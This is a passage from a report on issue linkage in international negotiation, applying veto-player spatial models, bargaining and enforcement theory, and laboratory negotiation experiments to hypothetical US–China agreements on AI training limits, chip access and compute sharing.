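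To apply it, give A's vector a weight *a* and B's a weight *b*. For (6, −2) and (−2, 6) to cancel, *b* would have to be three times *a* and *a* three times *b*, which is possible only if both are zero. A package therefore exists. When one government wants more of everything and saliences are equal, the vectors are (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They cancel with *a* = *b* = 1, so there is no package. The unequal saliences change the vectors to (−2, −8) and (8, 2), which cannot cancel, so a package exists.

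If the weighted vectors cancel, the players' weighted gains from a small step in any direction add up to zero, so they cannot all gain. Concavity rules out a large step as well, because no player's rate of gain rises along the way. The other half of the proof uses Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, to show that if no weights make the vectors cancel, some direction benefits everyone. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) sets out both halves for the equivalent problem of reducing several losses at once.

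Without concavity, the vectors may cancel even though a distant package would suit everyone. *Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* (2015) describes a government deciding how many troops to send to a war. It might like a large force best, because that would win, and a small group of observers next best. A medium force could be the worst choice, with heavy casualties and little chance of victory. Similarly, when negotiating how to verify AI limits, a government might prefer either thorough inspections or none to partial inspections that expose its secrets without catching cheats. Negotiators who tested only small steps would then wrongly conclude that no deal was possible.

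The rule also assumes that policy can move in every direction from the status quo. The package (0.5, −0.5) requires B's chip access to fall. If B has no access to begin with, A has nothing to take away, so that bargain is impossible.

### Rarely trapped, often with little to gain

Two players are stuck only if one of them already has its ideal policy or if their marginal-gain vectors point in exactly opposite directions. This happens often on a single issue, where the vectors can only point up or down. In the earlier example of a training limit, the players were stuck at every status quo from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. With two issues, the vectors can point in infinitely many directions, so exact opposition would be a coincidence. Miller (2014) finds in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that in two dimensions, the sets of policies that two voters prefer to a given point almost always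 overlap. With equal salience, the sets fail to overlap only if the point lies on the straight line between the voters' ideal points, and a line takes up no area in a plane.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the overlap may be tiny. In the earlier example, the governments have ideal points at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and equal salience. If the status quo moves slightly, to (0.1, −0.1), a package becomes possible, but the best equal deal only lowers each government's loss from 2.02 to 2. A small difference in priorities also produces little gain. With the status quo at (0, 0) and saliences of 1 and 1.1 for A and 1.1 and 1 for B, the best equal package reduces each loss by about 0.2 per cent, which would hardly justify sending delegations.

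Governments can also easily lose small gains through error, since they may misjudge what the other side wants or even what they want themselves. Martin and colleagues model such errors by letting each true ideal point lie anywhere within a certain distance of its estimated position. They count a change as an improvement only if everyone would prefer it wherever the true points lie. For two players, the stuck policies then include the efficient line and a band around it that extends as far as the possible error.

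In the example with ideal points at (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the status quo is about 1.41 from the efficient line, so some package is certain to help both governments as long as the error in each ideal point is smaller than that. The (1, 1) package is safe with errors of up to 0.71. The half-sized package (0.5, 0.5) is safe with errors of up to 1.06 and still delivers three-quarters of the gain. Governments that are unsure of each other's wishes may therefore do well to begin with a smaller exchange. When the status quo is only 0.14 from the line, as in the (0.1, −0.1) case, an error of that size is enough to leave no package that is certain to help both.

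### New veto players and further issues

Linking a second issue may bring another government into the negotiation. Suppose that A and B add chip access to their talks on safety limits and now need the consent of Government C, whose companies make chipmaking equipment. C's ideal point is (−2, −2), so it wants looser limits and less access. The (1, 1) package would raise C's loss from 8 to 18, so C would veto it.

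No other package would work either, because the three marginal-gain vectors, (6, −2), (−2, 6) and (−4, −4), add up to zero. Adding C has closed the whole winset that the second issue opened. The new veto player could also be domestic, such as a legislature that must approve changes to export law but has no say over the safety limits.

The status quo would also stay stuck if C's ideal point moved halfway towards it, to (−1, −1), because doubling C's weight would make the vectors cancel again. Tsebelis draws a similar case in which one of three veto players changes its position and policy still cannot move. The stuck policies formed a line with two players, but with three they fill a triangle, here with an area of 12 square units, and the status quo can shift a fair distance and stay inside it.

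A third government does not always eliminate every package. Given A's and B's positions, C does so only if its ideal point lies within about 35 per cent of the possible directions from the status quo. If C's ideal point were (1, 1), it would approve the deal that A and B wanted anyway.

Adding another issue may reopen the bargain. Suppose the three governments add a shared pool of compute, which C wants at level 4 and A and B want at 0. All three give it a salience of 1. The package (0.5, 0.5, 1) combines a smaller exchange of limits for chips with a modest pool. It lowers A's and B's losses from 10 to 9.5 and C's from 24 to 21.5. Without the pool, the same exchange would have lowered A's and B's losses to 8.5, so each accepts an extra loss of 1 to obtain C's consent.

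More generally, if there are at least as many issues as veto players, a package almost always exists, because the vectors can cancel only by coincidence. With fewer issues than veto players, whether a package exists depends on the players' positions. The table shows the chance that one exists if each player's vector is equally likely to point in any direction, independently of the others. The figures come from a formula that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962.

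| Veto players | 1 issue | 2 issues | 3 issues | 4 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 69% | 94% |

Real preferences are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide. If four AI issues reflect two underlying concerns, as the public record suggests for the United States and China, the two-issue column is probably more accurate than the four-issue column. The percentages also include packages too small to be worth negotiating. Even so, they suggest that a council with five vetoes, like the UN Security Council, would need to link more issues than a council with two.

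### When adding an issue is safe

Adding an issue cannot shrink the winset if the parties may leave that issue at its status quo and it brings in no new veto player. They can still adopt any deal they would have accepted before and leave the new issue unchanged, which gives every player exactly what it would have got without the linkage. The new winset therefore contains every deal in the old one, and may contain others.

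This guarantees that good deals remain possible, though the parties may take longer to reach them. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, notes that a legislature may refuse to pass a bill the president badly wants to extract concessions on other legislation. A government could likewise hold up a safety measure that both sides already support to win concessions on other issues. A tie-in would break the first condition if it required the governments to change policy on every issue, and C's arrival in the example above broke the second.

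Vetoes also protect the parties from a danger that bundling issues creates under majority rule. According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), an actor who controls the agenda can benefit from adding issues to a debate, even ones already settled to its liking. With enough issues, it can lead voters through a series of proposals to its favourite policy. This result holds for voting rules that give no single voter a veto. When every party has a veto, none has to accept a package that it considers worse than the status quo, however many issues the others add.

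### When the issues affect each other

So far each government has judged the two issues independently. With non-separable preferences, what a government wants on one issue depends on the outcome of the other. A simple way to represent this is to add an interaction term, *k* × *x*₁ × *x*₂, to each government's loss. In the example with ideal points at (3, −1) and (−1, 3), each coordinate is now the outcome that government wants on that issue if the other issue stays at 0.

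A positive *k* means that stricter limits and more chips are worse together than the sum of their separate effects. The exchange of chips for a training limit discussed earlier has this problem. With *k* = 1.5 for both governments, the (1, 1) package reduces each loss only to 9.5. The best equal exchange shrinks to about (0.57, 0.57), where both losses are about 8.9. A deal is still possible because the interaction hardly matters for very small steps, but the available gain falls by more than 40 per cent.

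A negative *k* means that the two changes support each other. For example, B might receive chips in data centres that inspectors can visit, which would make the limits easier to verify and might reassure B that A was complying too. With *k* = −1, the (1, 1) package lowers both losses to 7, and the (2, 2) package, which was no better than the status quo without the interaction, lowers them to 6. How negotiators design the two halves of a package can therefore matter as much as how far they move on each issue.

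Interactions also make the order of negotiations matter. With *k* = −1, B's preferred safety limit is −1 plus half its level of chip access. Once access rises above 2, B wants stricter limits than the status quo, as A does, and the two can agree on limits alone. But A would have to grant the chips first, which would raise its loss from 10 at the start to 18 at (0, 2). Settling both issues at once avoids the risk that B then refuses to agree to stricter limits.

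A related difficulty arises when separate teams negotiate each issue, because a team discussing only limits cannot say what its government wants until it knows what the other team will agree on chips. If each team assumes the other issue will stay at its status quo, both may report a deadlock that a joint negotiation would have resolved.

### The trades that Tsebelis leaves out

Tsebelis's theory already contains part of the mechanism behind package deals. His diagrams plot two issues, such as defence and social security budgets, with circular indifference curves, which give both issues equal weight. The winset of such a diagram would include the (1, 1) package, but the equal weights exclude bargains that depend on differences in salience, such as (0.5, −0.5).

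In a footnote to *Veto Players*, Tsebelis explains why he also leaves out vote trades, in which a player accepts a policy it dislikes because others promise that its preferences will decide another issue in the future. He accepts that such promises are possible, but argues that including them would make almost every outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible.

A small change to the first example illustrates his concern. Let B's ideal level of chip access be 5 instead of 3. The package (3, 2) then gives A the safety limit it wants most. A's loss falls only from 10 to 9, because it dislikes the extra chips, and B's falls from 26 to 25. An observer who saw only the safety issue would see B accept a limit four steps from its ideal. If an analyst may always explain such a concession by assuming a large enough unseen promise, no outcome could contradict the theory.

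But "almost every outcome" is too strong when the issues in the trade are known. With B's original ideal point, the lens contains no safety limit above 2, whatever the level of chip access. A party will concede on one issue only as much as its gain on the other is worth to it, and anyone who knows the parties' positions and saliences can calculate the limits. The problem Tsebelis describes arises mainly when the promised favour is unspecified.

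His exclusion makes the theory's predictions of gridlock less secure than its predictions that a change is possible. A change that is acceptable to every veto player remains acceptable when they can also make optional trades on other issues. But a prediction of gridlock means only that no deal exists given the issues and weights in the model. Someone who concludes from a deadlock over training limits that the United States and China can't agree on AI is assuming that they have nothing else to exchange.

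König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, found a large error of this kind in predictions of European Union votes. They examined 48 contested proposals for EU laws, using experts' estimates of each member state's position on each issue and how much it cared about that issue. Their model allowed for several issues within a proposal but treated each proposal separately. It predicted that governments would oppose a proposal in about 24 per cent of votes, but they did so in only about 2 per cent (14 of 719). Under unanimity rule, where one opponent is enough to block a law, the model predicted 47 votes against out of 240, but no government voted against.

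König and Junge then simulated trades by randomly linking proposals from the same policy area or the same period. Predicted support rose quickly when they linked only a few proposals. It did not when they used randomly generated positions, so adding dimensions alone did not explain the result. Koenig and Proksch (2006) had built such trades directly into a spatial model, in which member states treat the outcome without trades as the default and look for package deals that would improve on it.

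The simulation shows that trades could have produced the missing support, but not that governments made them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, may have avoided proposals that would fail, and ministers may have followed a norm of consensus. The sample also leaves out failed proposals, since the governments eventually adopted all 48. EU ministers vote together year after year, so one who breaks a promise will soon need the others' support again.

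Tsebelis's exclusion is therefore most reasonable where a government would have to concede now in return for a favour that nobody can guarantee. If two rival powers do not trust each other's promises, a prediction of gridlock may be right even though a suitable trade exists in principle. The exclusion is least reasonable where both sides can deliver at the same time, for example when one admits inspectors on the day the other ships the chips.

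## Bargaining models: exchange, tie-ins, private information and enforcement

Spatial models identify the packages that two governments would both accept if each knew what the other wanted and both kept their promises. Rival governments can't count on either condition. Economists and negotiation analysts have studied both problems for decades, mostly with examples from trade and pollution.

### Exchange and leverage

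A side payment could balance an agreement whose gains go mostly to one country, but Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, notes that governments seldom settle international disputes with cash. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, proposed instead pairing the agreement with another whose gains are skewed the other way, so that each country gains overall.

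Tollison and Willett contrasted this kind of exchange with most of the well-publicised linkages of their time, which seemed to them to be attempts by countries with a strong position in one area to extract concessions in others.

Joint talks also take more work. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022) describes an argument by Horn and Mavroidis about how fast that work grows as issues are added. If two governments each have two options on an issue, negotiators must consider four combinations. Two issues make eight combinations in separate talks but 16 in joint talks. By the same arithmetic, the four AI issues would make 16 combinations separately and 256 together. Negotiators can ignore most of these in practice, and the economist Giovanni Maggi has pointed out that the argument still needs empirical testing.

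### Adding and dropping issues

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treated the agenda as something the parties choose. He found that adding or dropping an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, and can also give a more powerful party one-sided gains. The invented figures below extend the earlier example, in which a stricter training limit gives Government A +6 and Government B −2, while a compute pool gives A −2 and B +6.

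| Change to the agenda | Before (A, B) | After (A, B) | Zone of possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the pool to talks on the limit | +6, −2 | +4, +4 | Created |
| Add the limit and the pool to an incident-reporting deal | +1, +1 | +5, +5 | Enlarged |
| Add inspections that cost B 3 | +4, +4 | +4, +1 | Shrunk |
| Add a ban on open weights that costs B 5 | +4, +4 | +4, −1 | Destroyed |
| Drop that ban again | +4, −1 | +4, +4 | Created |
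| Drop the pool | +4, +4 | +6, −2 | Destroyed |

Adding an issue helps when it gives a party something it values more than what it concedes. It can hurt only when the parties cannot leave the new issue at its status quo, for example because one party's legislature refuses to ratify any treaty without a ban on open weights.

Dropping an issue makes agreement easier if one side would lose more on that issue than it would gain from the rest of the package, but harder if the issue was that side's reason to agree. Negotiators who set aside the hardest issue to make progress may therefore remove the only thing that would have persuaded the other government.

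When only one side gains from a deal, it can get the other to agree by making failure worse for them. In the earlier example, A's threat to stop selling chips to B creates a zone of possible agreement, because B now prefers the limit to no deal. But A has only made refusal worse for B, so B has a reason to abandon the agreement as soon as it can get chips elsewhere.

Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding parties. In one of his examples, an owner wants to sell a business whose future value is uncertain, and the buyer dislikes risk more than the owner does. Suppose the expected value is 100, the owner would accept 90 to be rid of the risk, and the buyer would pay at most 70, so no price suits both. If the buyer brings in three identical partners as equal owners, the four together would pay up to 92.5, because each bears only a quarter of the risk. A new party that takes on some of the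 cost or risk can therefore make a deal possible, although a new veto player cannot enlarge the winset when the issues stay the same.

### Tie-ins among three countries

Supporters of tie-ins hope to stop countries from benefiting from one agreement while ignoring their duties under another. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, found that a tie-in can do this or have the opposite effect.

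One model of tie-ins has three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. Agreements are binding. Without a tie-in, a country may cooperate with one partner on trade and another on pollution, but under a tie-in, countries that cooperate on either issue must cooperate on both. Full cooperation is stable if no country or group could gain by proposing something else, given how the others would respond.

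The table gives the payoffs Conconi and Perroni calculated for two of their scenarios. In the first, imports are a large share of the goods countries consume, and any two countries would continue to limit pollution together if the third stopped. In the second, imports are a small share, and two countries would rather stop limiting pollution than continue without the third.

| Arrangement | Trade matters a lot | Trade matters little |
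|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 each | 0.907 each |
| One leaves the pollution agreement only | Leaver 0.742, others 0.697 | Leaver 0.936, others 0.867 |
| One leaves both agreements | Leaver 0.642, others 0.695 | Leaver 0.923, others 0.866 |
| All three cooperate on trade only | 0.696 each | 0.870 each |
| One leaves both, the others cooperate on trade only | Leaver 0.607, others 0.692 | Leaver 0.859, others 0.868 |

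When trade matters a lot and there is no tie-in, a country can leave the pollution agreement and keep its access to trade, which raises its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The other two countries could retaliate by polluting freely, but this would lower their payoffs from 0.697 to 0.696, so the leaver has no reason to fear it. With a tie-in, a country that leaves the pollution agreement must also leave the trade agreement, and its payoff would be only 0.642, so it stays.

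When trade matters little, a country's payoff rises from 0.907 to 0.923 even if it leaves both agreements. Without a tie-in, the other two would respond by ending their pollution agreement and cooperating on trade alone. That would raise their payoffs from 0.866 to 0.868 and cut the leaver's to 0.859, so no country leaves. The tie-in rules out this response by prohibiting single-issue agreements. The remaining pair could only end all cooperation, which would reduce their payoffs to 0.863, so they continue to limit pollution and the leaver benefits at their expense.

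Conconi and Perroni also tried 190 combinations of the import share and a measure of how countries value pollution damage. In 37 per cent of them, the tie-in changed whether full cooperation was stable. It made full cooperation stable in nine-tenths of those cases and unstable in the rest. These are shares of the combinations tried in a model, not the odds for a real treaty. The results also depend on how countries divide their gains. Under another standard bargaining rule, the tie-in makes no difference in either scenario in the table.

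Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins suit environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, and are more likely to obstruct agreements on large problems such as climate change. An AI training limit could well resemble the second case. If one country ignored the limit, the others might find it too dangerous to keep complying but still want to share compute among themselves, which a tie-in would not allow.

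With only two countries, such as the United States and China, these effects disappear because if one leaves, the other has no one left to cooperate with. They matter if an agreement expands to include the European Union or the countries that make chipmaking equipment.

Conconi also examined the opposite rule, separation, which forbids a country from using one issue to punish conduct on another. Separation usually reduces the penalty for leaving an agreement. But it can deter a country from leaving if the remaining countries, unable to exclude it from trade, would let the pollution agreement collapse.

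### Voting on whether to link

Conconi and Perroni took the tie-in rule as given. Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, asked whether countries would choose one. In their model, identical countries first vote on whether to combine two issues, and a single vote against keeps them separate. Each country then decides whether to sign. The signatories set their policies jointly, while the rest act alone.

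A package deal can link a public good, such as lower emissions, which benefits even countries that contribute nothing, to a club good, such as shared research, whose benefits go mainly to members. This gives countries that would otherwise free-ride a reason to contribute. However, countries unwilling to contribute to the public good now stay out of the club too, so the club may shrink.

In an invented example, ten countries could join a safety agreement, which protects everyone, and a compute-sharing agreement, which benefits only members. If the agreements are negotiated separately, three countries join the safety agreement and all ten join the compute-sharing agreement. Seven would join a single treaty covering both.

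| Position of a country | From safety | From compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agreements, shares compute but not the safety duties | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Linked treaty, member | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Linked treaty, outsider | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Carraro and Marchiori assume that countries vote very cautiously, each supporting linkage only if its worst possible payoff under the linked treaty is better than its best possible payoff under separate agreements. Here the worst is 11 and the best is 9, so all ten vote to link. If members got only 5.5 from safety, their total would be 8.5, which is less than 9, and every country would vote against linkage.

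A less cautious country might accept linkage more readily because it would not compare its worst prospect with its best. A majority vote would also make linkage easier to adopt, but the extra cost of joint negotiations would make it harder.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar combination for climate policy, in which members of a club would charge tariffs on imports from outsiders. According to Vaaßen, no coalition that cut emissions efficiently was stable in Nordhaus's simulations without these tariffs, but small tariffs were enough to sustain a large one. This is encouraging for agreements with many potential free-riders, but less relevant to a bargain between the United States and China, where the main obstacle is that both can veto. Both tie-in models also assume identical countries, so they leave out the differences in priorities that make an exchange of concessions worthwhile.

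### Why governments overstate their costs

A government gets more in return for a concession if the other side thinks the concession is painful. Suppose A gains 6 from the training limit. B loses either 1 or 5 from it, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can compensate B with compute, and A loses as much from each unit it transfers as B gains.

If A offers slightly more than 5, B always accepts and A keeps about 1. If A offers slightly more than 1, B accepts only when its cost is low. A then keeps about 5, which averages about 2.5 once refusals are counted, so A does better with the low offer. But when B's cost is 5, the talks fail even though the limit is worth more to A than it costs B. B cannot solve this by truthfully telling A that its cost is 5, because it would make the same claim if its cost were 1.

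An international agency may not solve the problem either. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* analyses a model in which states misrepresent their preferences to pull a common policy towards their preferred outcome. They delegate the decision to an international organisation only if their interests are fairly close and they are already fairly sure what the others want. Rivals with secret AI programmes are unlikely to meet either condition.

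Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) shows how to reduce such exaggeration by linking many decisions and giving each participant a fixed budget of claims across them. Suppose inspectors will ask to visit a country's data centres 100 times, and on average half the visits would expose something sensitive, but only the host knows which. If the host could object whenever it liked, it might call every visit sensitive. Under the mechanism, it must label exactly 50 visits sensitive and 50 harmless. A false objection to a harmless visit would use up an objection the host may need for a sensitive one, so its best policy is to be as truthful as the budget allows.

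The budget of objections usually differs from the number of sensitive visits. If the budget is 50 and 54 visits are sensitive, the host has to label four of them harmless. The average mismatch is about 19 per cent of visits when there are four visits and a budget of two objections, but about 4 per cent when there are 100 independent visits. The mechanism needs no payments, and Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the participants' average payoffs approach those they would get if everyone told the truth and the group always chose efficiently.

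The proof requires many decisions of the same kind, with costs that vary independently and at frequencies that everyone knows. The four AI issues do not meet these conditions. They are too few, and nobody knows how often a military exemption or a chip control is costly. One objection about military systems might matter more to a government than the other three issues combined. The costs are not independent either, since fear of falling behind could make a government dread concessions on several issues at once, and a budget would then force it to describe a real danger as minor.

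The mechanism is better suited to routine decisions after governments sign a treaty, such as those on inspection requests or licence applications. In the main negotiation, a government can use a more modest method and offer a choice of packages. If A offers B either a small compute pool with a mild limit or a large pool with a strict one, B's choice reveals something about its priorities, because a misleading choice would leave it with the package it likes less. B could still claim that both packages are inadequate.

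Governments may also learn only after signing what they gain or lose from an agreement. Vaaßen describes a model by Van Long and colleagues in which two countries agree on two issues before either knows how they will turn out. Each later learns its own result but cannot prove it to the other. If one treaty covers both issues, a country cannot leave just part of it. A country that gains 5 on one issue and loses 3 on the other will stay, and its partner keeps the benefit of cooperation on both. A country that gains 3 and loses 5 will leave, which also ends cooperation on the issue where it gained, while separate treaties would have preserved it.

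Allowing partial exit would turn the linked treaty back into two separate ones. Van Long and colleagues found that linkage is worthwhile only under restrictive conditions. Vaaßen added shocks that hit both countries at once and found that they make linkage even less attractive relative to separate treaties. Such shocks are a serious concern for AI, where one technical advance could change the value of several commitments within months.

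### Pooled enforcement

No court can force the United States or China to obey an AI treaty, so each must prefer compliance to cheating. The standard model assumes that a cheater gains once and then loses the benefits of cooperation in every later period. Cooperation holds if:

*G* ≤ *δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *L*

*G* is the one-time gain from cheating, *L* is the loss in each later period, and *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, treats *δ* as a combination of a government's patience and the chance that the relationship continues. If *δ* is 0.5, the later losses are worth (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) × *L* today, which adds up to *L*, the loss in a single period.

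Suppose two governments cooperate on two issues and punish cheating on either one by ending cooperation on both. Limão explains that a government that expects to lose cooperation on both issues anyway has no reason to cheat on only one. The calculation must therefore include the gains from cheating on both issues as well as the losses from ending cooperation on both.

| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Discounted future loss | Result |
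|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone | 4 | 2 | Fails |
| Issue 2 alone | 1 | 4 | Holds |
| Both, with punishments tied | 5 | 6 | Both hold |
| Issue 2 alone, if its loss is only 2 | 1 | 2 | Holds |
| Both tied, if issue 2's loss is only 2 | 5 | 4 | Both fail |

On issue 2, the loss from cheating exceeds the gain by 3, which covers the shortfall of 2 on issue 1. If the loss on issue 2 were only 2, it would exceed the gain by just 1, too little to cover the shortfall. Linking the punishments would then destroy an agreement on issue 2 that would have held by itself. The governments would do better to keep issue 2 separate and accept that they cannot enforce issue 1.

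The result also depends on the discount factor. Cooperation on issue 1 alone requires a factor of at least two-thirds, while the successful linked arrangement requires about 0.45. Linkage therefore lets less patient governments cooperate, but a government that expects a decisive lead in AI within a few years may put so little weight on later losses that it would cheat anyway.

Pooled enforcement still requires good verification. The calculation assumes that the victim notices cheating after one period. If it takes two, the cheater collects the gain twice and is punished later. In the successful linked case, the gain rises from 5 to 7.5 and the discounted loss falls from 6 to 3, so cooperation fails on both issues. Tied punishments also make mistakes more harmful, because a false accusation about one issue ends cooperation on the other as well.

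The threat of punishment must also be believable. After one side cheats, both may prefer to restore cooperation, at least on the issue that was working. Limão assumes permanent punishment but acknowledges that governments might not carry it out. He expects that allowing for renegotiation would reduce how much cooperation either kind of agreement can sustain, without changing the general pattern.

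### When linked punishments help

The idea of pooling enforcement comes from research on price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, found that firms that meet in several markets can collude more effectively under some conditions. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, emphasises a case from the same article in which linkage makes no difference. If the parties are identical, the issues are identical and each issue's payoffs are independent of the other's, linkage doubles both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it. Two copies of issue 1 would have a gain of 8 and a loss of 4, and would fail just as one does.

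Linkage can help governments cooperate even on two identical issues if the payoff from one depends on the outcome of the other, as Spagnolo (1999) argued in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*. Suppose a government that cheats on either issue gains 4 and loses 3, so neither agreement holds. If the issues are substitutes, a second success adds less than the first, and losing both hurts more than twice as much as losing one. A government that cheats on both might then gain 6 instead of 8 and lose 7 instead of 6. Both agreements would hold if the governments punished cheating on either issue by ending cooperation on both.

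Linking issues can do harm if they are complements, meaning that success on one makes success on the other more valuable. Suppose a country that cheats on either issue alone gains 2 and loses 3, so both agreements hold. Cheating on both might gain 6 and lose only 5, in which case tying the agreements together would make both fail. A training limit combined with restrictions on how a country uses imported chips could have this problem, since diverted chips are most useful to a government that also plans to break the limit.

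In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo applied the theory to governments and suggested that they delegate complementary issues to separate national agencies. Each agency would then respond only to cheating on its own issue. Conconi doubts this would work in practice, because a government has an incentive to take back control when a dispute arises, and other countries will expect it to.

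In Limão's model, two countries set tariffs and tax pollution. Linking the two policies can create enforcement power or reallocate it. If the policies are independent, linkage only reallocates it, so countries cooperate more on the issue that was harder to enforce and less on the other. For example, pollution taxes and tariffs might both rise. An AI treaty might similarly set a stricter training limit in exchange for tolerating more violations of a compute-sharing agreement.

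Linkage can create enforcement, and so improve cooperation on both issues, when higher tariffs make higher pollution taxes more attractive to a government. Limão calls such policies complements, and the apparent conflict with Spagnolo is mostly a difference in vocabulary. Cooperation means lowering tariffs but raising pollution taxes, so when the policy levels are complements, cooperating on one issue makes cooperating on the other less attractive. In Spagnolo's terms, the two acts of cooperation are substitutes.

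In Limão's model, this happens only if pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and the industries that compete with imports are not too powerful. Another economist, Josh Ederington, found no benefit from linked enforcement when pollution is purely local and punishment is permanent. The benefits of linkage therefore depend on details that negotiators would have to establish for each pair of AI issues.

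Maggi (2016) brought much of this work together in a single model. According to Conconi's survey, he distinguishes three forms of linkage: negotiating issues jointly, punishing violations across issues, and using one agreement to encourage countries to join another. Vaaßen reports that none of these helps when the issues are alike and independent. Cross-issue punishment may help if the issues affect one another, and all three forms may help if the issues differ in how much is at stake for each country. Even then, some participants can end up worse off than without linkage.

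AI issues differ and affect one another, so linkage could work under Maggi's results. Those results do not establish that it would, because interactions between issues can either strengthen or weaken enforcement.

### When one side delivers first

Some concessions are impossible to take back. A government can't make another country's engineers forget what they have learned, or inspectors forget what they have seen. If one side makes such a concession first, the other may no longer need to keep its own promise.

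The order of concessions changes the bargain. As a package, the limit and the compute pool give A and B +4 each. Suppose instead that A supplies the pool first, which puts A at −2 and B at +6, and the two governments negotiate the limit afterwards. The limit would still add 6 to A's payoff and take 2 from B's. A has already given up the pool, which was B's reason to accept the limit, so B will veto it unless A offers something more. If they can use money and split the remaining gain equally, A pays B 4, and A finishes with 0 and B with 8. If they cannot use money, A stays at −2.

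A binding first agreement has a similar effect, because it becomes the fallback if later talks fail. Conconi's survey includes an example from the economist Brian Copeland, in which countries that export goods whose production pollutes do better if they secure free trade before they negotiate on pollution. Free trade indirectly commits them to pollute more, so the other countries have more to lose if the pollution talks collapse. Importers of those goods therefore prefer to negotiate both issues together.

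Delivering in stages can protect the side that goes first. Suppose A provides something worth 3 to B each year, and B accepts restrictions that lower its payoff by 1 a year. If B cheats, it gains 1 once and then loses a net benefit of 2 a year. With a discount factor of 0.5, that future loss is worth 2, which is more than the gain, so B complies. If A instead delivers everything in the first year, the total value to B is the same (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6), but B then has nothing further to gain from A. It will abandon the restrictions to gain 1 a year unless something else stops it.

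Staged delivery can still fail if each delivery makes B more powerful or less dependent. Suppose both governments know that after five years B will be able to make for itself everything that A supplies. In the fifth year B has no future deliveries to protect, so it would cheat. A expects this and refuses to deliver that year. The fourth year then becomes the last year of deliveries, and the same reasoning rules out each year back to the first. Cooperation is more likely if neither side can predict when B will become self-sufficient, because B always has some future benefit to lose.

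A country that is gaining power can exploit an agreement without openly cheating. It may comply but demand better terms, knowing that the other side would now lose too much by walking away. A government that foresees this may be right to refuse the original bargain, even if the terms look generous at signing and both sides would benefit for the first few years.

A package has to leave both sides with something to lose if they break it. To reduce the risk that one side takes its benefit and then reneges, negotiators can make both concessions at the same time or choose benefits that stop when compliance stops. For instance, rented access to compute is easier to withdraw than chips the other side already owns, but it would make the receiving government depend on its rival, which Beijing already seems reluctant to do.

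Changes of leadership add another difficulty, because a president about to leave office may care little about future punishment, and a successor may not value what the predecessor obtained. Conconi suggests that new leaders can learn about each other by cooperating on one issue before they take risks on others. A strict tie-in would prevent such a trial, because the governments would have to cooperate on all the linked issues or none.

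## Laboratory experiments on negotiating several issues at once

Both sides may overlook a worthwhile package. Psychologists and economists have run mock negotiations in the laboratory to study how often people find such packages. Typically, each participant gets a private table showing how many points each outcome is worth to them. The researchers know everyone's table, so they can compare the deal the participants reach with the best deals available.

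### Splitting each issue or trading across issues

In *Compromise and logroll*, Froman and Cohen (1970) compared the efficiency of compromise, in which the parties meet somewhere in the middle on each issue, with that of logrolling, in which each party gives way on the issue it cares less about. Suppose two negotiators, A and B, divide ten units on each of two issues. Each unit of the first issue is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, while each unit of the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 20 points. If A takes all of the first issue and B takes all of the second, each gets 30.

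| Agreement | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues equally | 20 | 20 |
| A takes all of the first issue, B all of the second | 30 | 30 |

An equal split on every issue looks fair, and the negotiators may never learn that each of them got a third less than they could have.

In this example a compromise is wasteful but possible. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013) describes an experiment that comes closer to a deadlock between veto players. Business students played the owner and the would-be buyer of a service station. The owner wanted more than $500,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $400,000, so no price suited both. But the owner also wanted a job after returning from a long trip, and the buyer would need a manager. A price of $395,000 plus the job would satisfy both.

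Only 39 per cent of the pairs found a deal of this kind. The figure rose to 76 per cent when the researchers told buyers to imagine what the owner was thinking and why he was selling. Telling buyers to imagine the owner's feelings raised it to 54 per cent, which was not a statistically significant increase. The second issue made agreement possible, as in spatial models, but most pairs missed it unless somebody prompted the buyer to think about what else the owner might want.

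Kagel and colleagues (2011) also found that having more to trade can help. Participants playing legislators bargained over a policy and, in some cases, over private benefits. The benefits raised total welfare, even after their cost was subtracted, and helped secure compromises. However, the legislators needed only a coalition, not everyone's consent.

### Discussing issues together or one at a time

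Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, gave three-person groups three issues with five options each, which makes 125 possible packages. Groups settled the issues either in sequence or as a package, and decided either by majority or by unanimity. Groups that took the issues in sequence were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements.

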